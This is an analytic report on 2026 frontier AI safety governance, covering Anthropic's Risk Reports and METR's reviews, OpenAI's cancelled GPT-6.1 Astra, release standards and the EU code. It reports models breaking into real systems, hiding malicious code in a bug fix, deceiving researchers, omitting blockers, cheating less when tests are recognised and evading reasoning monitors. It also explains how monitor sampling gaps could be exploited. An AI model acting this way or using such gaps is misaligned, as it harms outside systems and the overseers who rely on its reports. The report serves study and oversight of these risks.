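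Williams and Freund were also impressed by what Anthropic offered in return. The Risk Reports cover some models that the company uses only internally, which can be dangerous before any release, and explain why it decided to go ahead. In March 2026, no other leading developer did this in a structured way. The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with dates, replaced a Level 4 that Anthropic had never clearly defined. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost. Williams and Freund also thought it healthy that the company kept revising the policy. They concluded that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies responded.

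Reports are a good substitute for a binding promise only if someone can check that they are honest. In version 3.0, Anthropic required a full outside review only when a report covered a highly capable model and left out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand a review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewers, which answers part of the complaint that Anthropic evaluates itself. In July, however, Anthropic reduced guaranteed access to fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

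### Crossing a threshold without the promise

An early test of the argument about incentives came on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated research threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. (METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains.)

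Such a declaration could have forced Anthropic to choose between a pause and the exception under the old policy, while the new one called for the work in the company's plan. Anthropic declared the threshold met before any model had clearly crossed it, which fits the view that lighter consequences lead to franker assessments. But this is only one case, and another explanation is that the declaration appeared in a filing for the company's sale of shares to the public, where leaving out a known risk can have legal consequences.

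Twenty days later, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It was also delaying the training of its latest model, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced these steps, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants companies to slow down enough to develop it safely.

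Karnofsky had not expected a policy like this one to make any leading company slow down significantly on its own, and Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely even while the promise was in force. Anthropic's decision suggests that a company can show restraint without having promised it. Under the old promise, Anthropic would also have needed the matching safeguards in place before starting again. But the most capable models would have needed safeguards at Level 4 or higher, and the company had never worked out in detail what those levels required.

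## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's review of the evidence

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it committed to publishing Risk Reports, in which it has to argue that catastrophes are unlikely. It infers the risk from what its models can do, how they behave in tests and how well its safeguards work. It can't measure the risk directly, as Waymo can by comparing its crashes with those of human drivers, because nobody can release a thousand dangerous models and count how many sabotage their developer.

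Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), from February, covers the company's activities as a whole and rates four threats in words. The second report, from August, rates them again:

| Threat | What Anthropic fears | February | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later renamed misalignment in high-stakes settings | A model with wide access tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible | Low |
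| Automated research | AI speeds up research enough to upset the balance of power, perhaps while pursuing dangerous goals | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | AI helps individuals or small groups with limited resources to get them | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | AI helps better-resourced groups to create something far worse than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

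### How the August argument fits together

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 14 August and covers events up to 15 July. Its section on misalignment deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic plans to use only internally. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that safeguards fail to stop. It lists eight routes to such harm, including planting security holes and corrupting the training data of later models. It treats harm by other routes and misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose separately, and argues that both add little to the risk.

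Three sources of harm remain. One is misalignment that Anthropic already knows about. Another is unknown misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it affects the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations. The last is unknown misalignment that is context-dependent, appearing only in conditions rare enough for tests to miss. For each source,

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop.

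Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure the terms. That is fair, but the breakdown does let a reader see which claim supports which part of the conclusion:

| Source of harm | Does it exist? | How much harm would it do? | Would safeguards stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Yes | Little (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
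| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate claim | Little, with less confidence (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3. It says that experience with its earlier models and the results of its alignment assessment each make pervasive misalignment "unlikely", and that experiments in deliberately training misaligned models and a review of how it trained the models being assessed each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic argues that together these reasons make it very unlikely. But the reasons share assumptions, so together they probably reduce the odds by much less than independent reasons would. Four independent reasons that each cut the odds by a factor of five would cut them by a factor of 625.

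Claim 5 depends partly on the argument Anthropic had made for Mythos Preview, that a model would probably misbehave more than once and so be detected. The strength of this argument depends on where the model acts. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, one monitor checks a quarter of the consequential actions that agents take through Anthropic's most common coding software, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which a model seems to be using tools. If a model misbehaved ten times, the monitor would have a 94 per cent chance of reading at least one case in the first setting and a 2 per cent chance in the second. Another monitor reads every reasoned response from the most common agent software, which makes detection there more likely, but a model that knew the sampling rates could choose to misbehave where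 less is checked.

### If models can hide what they are doing

Most of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are skills for evading checks, such as reasoning without writing it down, disguising an action, or misbehaving only at well-chosen moments. In Anthropic's tests, its models were poor at all of these.

A clean test is good evidence against hidden misalignment only if the test would have found it. Suppose that, before any testing, a model has a 1 per cent chance of pervasive misalignment and a 10 per cent chance of the context-dependent kind. If the model is bad at hiding, tests might catch nine in ten cases of the first and eight in ten of the second, so clean results would lower the chances to about 0.1 and 2 per cent. If the model is good at hiding, the tests might catch nothing, and the chances would stay at 1 and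 10 per cent. Monitoring would also miss more once the model was in use. With invented figures for the harm, in arbitrary units, the expected harm is:

| Source of harm | Model bad at hiding | Model good at hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | 100% × 1 × 10% = 0.1 | 100% × 1 × 90% = 0.9 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1% × 1,000 × 50% = 0.5 | 1% × 1,000 × 90% = 9 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 2% × 100 × 20% = 0.4 | 10% × 100 × 90% = 9 |
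| Total | 1.0 | 18.9 |

So the risk is about 19 times as high if Claim 1 is false, even though the test results are identical. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of that would expect a harm of

0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 18.9 ≈ 2.8,

and two thirds of it would come from the case in which the model is good at hiding. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail along with Claim 1, and the first limitation it lists is that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

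Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now. But the evidence for it comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them from those tests. The evidence also depends heavily on reading the model's written reasoning. As with Mythos Preview, some of that reasoning leaked into the scoring during training, in an estimated 2.7 per cent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

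### A higher rating for the same model

Anthropic raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" because it was more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity tests, the same reason it gave in the Mythos 5.1 system card. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating.

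In one of those incidents, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times between 25 and 28 July, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to approve the change. Anthropic had not seen the transcripts when it published its report.

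Nobody retrained Mythos 5 during the exercise, but by the end Anthropic had less reason to be confident about it. In the worked example, if such news doubled the chance that the model is good at hiding, from 10 to 20 per cent, the expected harm would rise from 2.8 to 4.6 without any change in the model. The two reports don't isolate this effect perfectly, because the February rating was for Claude Opus 4.6, an older and less capable model, but the reason Anthropic gave was uncertainty.

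Mowshowitz doubts that the arguments ever supported "very low". Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that it used "low" more loosely in Claim 8, but that would show how imprecise the word is.

The decision was also disputed inside Anthropic. The company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to review the draft for omissions. The model spent 24 minutes on the review, which Anthropic published. It wrote that the change of rating "was genuinely contested inside the company" and that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the model's criticisms were fair.

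Anthropic's next findings suggest that the caution was justified. Anthropic began reviewing its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case that the first search had missed, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The fourth break-in happened in January. In February, when Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as very low, it did not know that a version of the model had already attacked an outside system.

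### The missing classifiers

Anthropic also raised a risk rating for an earlier period. In May 2025 it introduced classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that would have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker.

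The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked, so there was nothing to review. When Anthropic discovered the problem, it had another Claude model read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the rest came from people testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse.

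Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap caused real harm, but it raised its February assessment of the risk from known weapons from "very low" to "low" because the February report had not considered the contractor platforms. This is a clearer case of lost assurance than the misalignment rating, because the correction concerns the same models in the same month. In February, Anthropic had evidence of how well its classifiers worked where they ran, but it assumed that they ran everywhere they were needed.

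The company also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is sound, because the number of undiscovered faults depends on how long each one lasts. If a company introduces two serious faults a year and finds each after a month, it has an average of about 0.17 undiscovered faults at any time. If it finds each after 11 months, the average is about 1.8. One long-lived fault is therefore evidence that the company finds faults slowly, which makes it more likely that others remain undiscovered.

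The August report gives other examples. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misaligned behaviour out of the training data had not worked for several generations of models. An agent that nobody was monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff learned of it only from the damage. As ai.rud.is argues, these specific accounts are more informative than the ratings. But they also give readers reason to be less certain about any safeguard that Anthropic describes as working.

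### METR's review of the February evidence

A developer can't settle on its own whether its evidence is good enough, so Anthropic asked METR to review the February report's section on automated research and gave it additional unpublished material. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to do its researchers' work, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to support it.

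Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests gave little evidence of what it could not do. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. A larger survey would not have fixed this, because that answer would still have covered every probability below 50 per cent. METR rated the coarse answers a significant issue and the small sample a minor one.

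Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds, and that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but noted that the company followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, since it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

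Two of METR's objections concern Anthropic's argument and would have remained even with a perfect survey. The first is that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. The second is that Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without showing that AI research would be automated first.

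METR wrote that on the original report's evidence alone, it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since February. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any important field. Some unpublished material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also supported the conclusion but was not enough by itself.

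This later evidence confirmed the conclusion but did not improve the original argument. Anthropic had to decide how to use Opus 4.6 before it had months of public experience with the model. It will never have such experience with Model 2, because the public can't use that model. Outsiders may therefore have the least evidence about the most capable models, at least until developers let them study internal use directly.

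METR's independence was limited because Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though it removed nothing. The next review of this kind was narrower. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work on the August report as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of it. They expect different terms in future. A reviewer working only from the report can find a gap in its reasoning, but would have had little chance of finding the missing classifiers in February, because the February report did not mention the platforms.

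### Clean results from a model that recognises tests

Evaluation awareness weakens even a complete and accurate set of results. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise provide evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. If a model passed 1,000 tests but recognised 990 of them, the other ten would show only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 4, whereas passing 1,000 unrecognised tests would show that it is below about 3 in 1,000.

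That is the worst case, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. Anthropic argues that awareness only partly undermines its assessments, but its report lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes. Mowshowitz replies that a dangerously misaligned model would be more likely than others to exploit its awareness. If so, tests lose most of their value for the models that people most need to catch.

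GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of OpenAI's traditional tests, and an experiment in the August report shows how recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, then gave it programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, and it cheated often. When researchers described the same tasks as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and its reasoning often explained that the test called for not cheating. Before this training, the model had cheated about as much with that description as without it. A developer that looked only at results from the tasks described as a test would have underestimated how much the training had changed the model.

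A model can also treat the real world as a test. In the worst of the four break-ins, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. It wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. But Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that it was not, and judged the model's actions consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

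A model's stated belief is a poor guide to whether it would behave differently elsewhere. Counting how often a model mentions being tested may miss awareness that it doesn't write down, and may include claims that serve mainly as excuses. More realistic tests, such as OpenAI's replays of real conversations, avoid some of this difficulty but can't reproduce a rare opportunity to do serious damage.

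### What "low" commits Anthropic to

Anthropic doesn't strictly define "low" or "very low". Because "low" ranks above "very low", the company had to admit publicly that the risk from misalignment had gone up. But a reader can't calculate the assurance gap from the word "low". Suppose people would tolerate a 1 in 1 million chance of a catastrophe each year. If "low" means 1 in 10,000, the gap is two orders of magnitude, and if it means 1 in 100, the gap is four.

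The argument for stating likelihoods in words is that readers would take a number as a sign of knowledge that nobody has. On automated research, Anthropic says that its staff "do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", so a single figure would hide their disagreement. People might also multiply a guess by other guesses and treat the product as a measurement. Aviation regulators similarly avoid putting a number on the likelihood of software failure.

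Anthropic puts the chance that a given group tries to make a novel biological weapon at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The estimates that Anthropic cites for the overall risk range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is the result for ten such groups.

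The range is imprecise, spanning a factor of 400, but people can argue with it. Mowshowitz thinks that 5 to 20 per cent is far too low given the history of accidental releases, and that the odds of success should depend on how much the AI helps. Anthropic rates the threat "low", but that rating can cover a large expected loss. It notes that a 1 per cent annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The top of its range is a 0.2 per cent annual chance, but it expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, so the expected damage would be at least twice as large.

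METR's review provides perhaps the best argument for using numbers. If the survey had offered only the word "unlikely", nobody outside Anthropic could have seen how weak the evidence was. Because the form also included "<50% chance", METR could point out that this answer did not justify "very low", and suggested that an option of less than 1 per cent would be closer to those words. A wide range, with the reasons for each end, would express Anthropic's uncertainty honestly and still allow this kind of check.

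However, putting numbers on the risks would not be enough to decide what the company should do. In February, Anthropic summarised all four risks as low and concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test. In August, it raised the misalignment rating, corrected another rating and reached the same conclusion. Neither report sets a rating at which the conclusion would change.

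## Release standards in OpenAI's shelved model and the EU code of practice

A release standard sets in advance the point at which a developer will decide not to release a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI showed that it had such a point when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model ignored instructions during internal testing and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).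 *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a similar account from the New York Times. Jain's description does not include a rate of deception or the limit that the model exceeded.

GPT-6.1 Astra should have been much better than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released at the start of September, especially at handling tasks without human help. That strength probably made its faults matter more, since people might not be watching when it overstepped. A rate of overstepping that was tolerable in GPT-6 Astra could therefore have been too high in its successor. OpenAI reasons similarly about hacking. Its *Path to Astra* calls for "a very high standard for alignment" in models with advanced hacking skills, because they could do harm by themselves if misaligned. As a second layer, it calls for safeguards that quickly detect and contain misaligned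 actions.

Cancelling a release protects the public but not the company's own systems, or anyone else's that the model can reach from inside. An unreleased model did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore added an earlier gate, which OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes as a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, places it before "broader" internal deployment, so some staff may work with a model before it passes. (Chris Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.)

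OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. GPT-6.2 Astra had come out the day before, seven weeks after the cancellation. The public therefore got a successor to GPT-6 Astra two and a half to seven weeks later than OpenAI had planned. The delay was fairly small, though OpenAI may not have known in September how long it would be.

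### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released with it, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. Both took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

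OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives this last problem, which it calls "blocker deception", a separate page. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of twelve monthly sales reports, but one is missing. A model that summarises eleven and doesn't mention the twelfth leaves the manager with a wrong figure and no reason to doubt it. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce such omissions, but people using the model through other software may not benefit. The fault got worse, and although it seems milder than what Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra, it is also a form of deception.

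Two more findings affect how far the other results can be trusted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Neither of these is harmful in itself, but together they mean that a new model could be worse than the old one even if their scores are the same. For example, an old model and a new one might each misbehave in 10 of 1,000 test runs, with the old model recognising 200 of the runs as tests and the new one recognising 600. If both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test, the old model misbehaved in 10 of the other 800 runs, or 1.25 per cent, and the new one in 10 of 400, or 2.5 per cent. The new model would then be twice as likely to misbehave in real use. This is the worst case, and OpenAI's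 models may well behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test.

### Whether outsiders can tell that it passed

To check that a model passed, an outsider would need the limit and the model's score on the same test. The failed model's score would also help. OpenAI's launch post compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much better the new model is than the one OpenAI shelved.

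GPT-6 Astra passed in September, so matching that model should have been roughly enough in November if the standard was the same. But the standard may have risen. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, as saying that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". If GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than GPT-6 Astra, it should need better alignment scores, but on most tests it didn't get them. OpenAI might have made up the difference with stronger monitoring or other safeguards, but outsiders can't judge those from alignment scores.

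OpenAI publishes a lot about its tests. The alignment chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects warnings, how it behaves when its search tool is broken, and whether it exploits a planted weakness while working on a difficult hacking problem. It also reports outside evaluations by AISI and by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. A developer would find it harder to report only the flattering results from so many tests.

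The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* strongly objects to drawing qualitative conclusions about alignment from "quantitative data on mundane use case tests". The objection is fair for many of the tests, because a model that is honest about a broken search tool may still behave badly when it could take over a server. The objection is less fair for the test with the planted weakness, which is much closer to what happened in July.

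The best public evidence that OpenAI's standard can stop a release is that GPT-6.1 Astra failed it. When a company approves every model it builds, outsiders can't tell whether its standard is high or whether it has one at all. OpenAI gave up the planned launch of a flagship model and accepted bad publicity, which it probably wouldn't have done just for show. But one failure shows only that the standard requires better behaviour than Astra's, without showing how much better a model must behave to pass.

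Repeated attempts also make a pass less convincing. Suppose a model with a serious hidden fault has a 10 per cent chance of getting through the tests. If a developer builds five such models and releases the first that passes, the chance that one of them gets through is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

The problem is worse if the developer learns from each failure which behaviour the tests detect and trains away only that behaviour. If GPT-6.2 Astra began as a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra, its pass is weaker evidence than a first-time pass on tests that nobody had used to guide its training.

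Outside assessors could settle some of this without publishing details that would help attackers. An assessor who knew both the limits and the scores could simply report whether a model had passed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot scheme the day before the GPT-6.2 launch. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. The scheme probably started too late to reveal much about GPT-6.2 Astra.

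A published safety case would help too. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, it posted *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as the safety cases for aircraft or nuclear power.

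### What "sufficiently minimize" means

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of April 2025) sets the company's rules for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model at the High level, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical.

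OpenAI's staff first list the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a threshold for its performance. They put the results in a Safeguards Report, along with the remaining risk and any weaknesses in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, can then recommend deployment or ask for more tests or better safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

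The thresholds for single safeguards can be numbers, but the overall test is a judgement. Suppose a filter must block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and it does. If 1,000 people a year seriously try to get help with a weapon and each makes one attempt, ten will get past the filter. The Safety Advisory Group still has to decide whether ten is few enough, because the word "sufficiently" doesn't specify a number.

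The framework also lists arguments OpenAI might use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. One is that the model applies human values in new situations and has shown very few signs of deception or scheming. Another is that it reliably follows instructions, even vague ones. The other three are that the model can't act alone, that people and other AI systems would catch it in time, and that it has no access to anything dangerous. The faults Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra would undermine the first two arguments. The other three might still support restricted use inside the company, but they are hard to make for a product that people would buy largely because it can work alone on real systems.

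EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two categories. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of any model rated Critical until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had also promised to update the framework before any model reached that rating. By releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI implied that it had found adequate safeguards for a model it thinks could create an unprecedented danger. That is a much stronger claim than that the model tells the truth about missing files, and most of the published alignment scores have little bearing on it.

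### When a rival is careless

The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, summarizes the clause as "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after the framework came out.

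The main objection is that a safety standard should depend on the stakes. A biological weapon kills as many people whichever company's model helped to make it, and one company's careless release doesn't make the public more willing to accept an attack. Such a release may even be a reason for other companies to be stricter. If people will tolerate one such attack a century from all AI models combined, and a rival's model alone is likely to cause that many, then any risk from OpenAI's model would exceed that limit.

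The clause makes more sense when attackers can switch between models. An attacker needs help from only one of them. If a rival's equally capable model answers every dangerous question, OpenAI's filters prevent few attacks, while they still get in the way of legitimate biologists. (This is an argument from marginal risk, the same idea that Anthropic used when it rewrote its policy.)

A competitor's carelessness would not have justified releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, because the risks from misaligned models add up. Suppose OpenAI's model and a rival's each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on their own initiative, for a total of about 2 per cent. If OpenAI responded to its rival's carelessness by accepting a 2 per cent risk from its own model, the total would rise to about 3 per cent.

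Under its own conditions, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done what it seems to have done, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. To avoid a race to the bottom, it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to prove it.

This last condition would still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a great deal. If they stopped 99 per cent of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 20 per cent, OpenAI could go down to 21 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent such a fall, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. The public announcement is easier for outsiders to enforce, since they would at least know that something had changed and could ask why.

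Competitors can also affect the standard without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, its considerations include "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what other companies have released and how well they seem to protect it. The special conditions don't apply to that ordinary judgement. A careless rival could therefore make OpenAI more willing to accept a given risk even if OpenAI never formally adjusted its requirements.

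### Tiers, acceptance and margins in the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more structured. Developers define tiers for each major risk, decide how much risk they will accept, and leave a safety margin. OpenAI publicly summarizes how it does this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. That framework covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion, a far broader definition of serious harm than the Preparedness Framework's.

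OpenAI's tiers describe what a model can do. For loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, they are:

| Tier | Ability to do work | Ability to avoid detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but not as well as experts | Deceives only in narrow situations, with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of checks, including monitoring of its reasoning |
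| 3 | Beats the best experts at most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect that it is evading human control, or rule it out |

OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence an election, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

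Whether OpenAI can release a model depends on the residual risk, which is the risk left after safeguards, and not just on the model's tier. A Tier 2 model that can only edit files on an isolated computer might be acceptable, while the same model with access to a bank's payment system might not be. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI can't deploy the model until it adds enough safeguards. The company doesn't attach a number to "acceptable".

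A numerical release standard would need a margin for chance in the test results. Suppose a developer will accept a model that deceives its user in at most 1 per cent of long tasks, and tests each candidate on 500 of them. If the developer passed every model with five or fewer cases of deception, a model with a true rate of 1.5 per cent would pass about 24 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, the developer can allow at most one case in the 500 tasks.

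The drawback of the stricter rule is that a model with a true rate of 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the limit, would fail about 26 per cent of the time. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to drop the margin after such a failure, but would do better to run more tests, which reduce the chances of both wrongly passing and wrongly failing a model.

OpenAI's own example of a margin is how it assigns models to tiers. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic did much the same when it activated its Level 3 safeguards. OpenAI also treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people often find ways to get more out of a model after its release.

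The developer is the first to judge whether all this is adequate. OpenAI's leaders get recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, and from outside experts "as available and appropriate". The company then writes down why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. If the reason is that no known jailbreak works, for instance, a new jailbreak should reopen the decision. CIO Dive notes that the code also requires technical documentation for EU officials to review. The officials can challenge a weak justification, but they start from tiers and limits that the developer chose. Two developers could set different limits for the same danger, and both might satisfy the officials if each gave good reasons.

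### A hazard scale set by the government

Lehane concedes that the leading AI companies "largely set their own rules", and wants Congress to replace those rules with mandatory requirements based on what models can do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US proposal from November 2026, would take the choice of levels away from the companies. The document is unsigned, so readers can't tell who is responsible for it.

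Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The proposal draws on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels, which Anthropic also drew on for its AI Safety Levels. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

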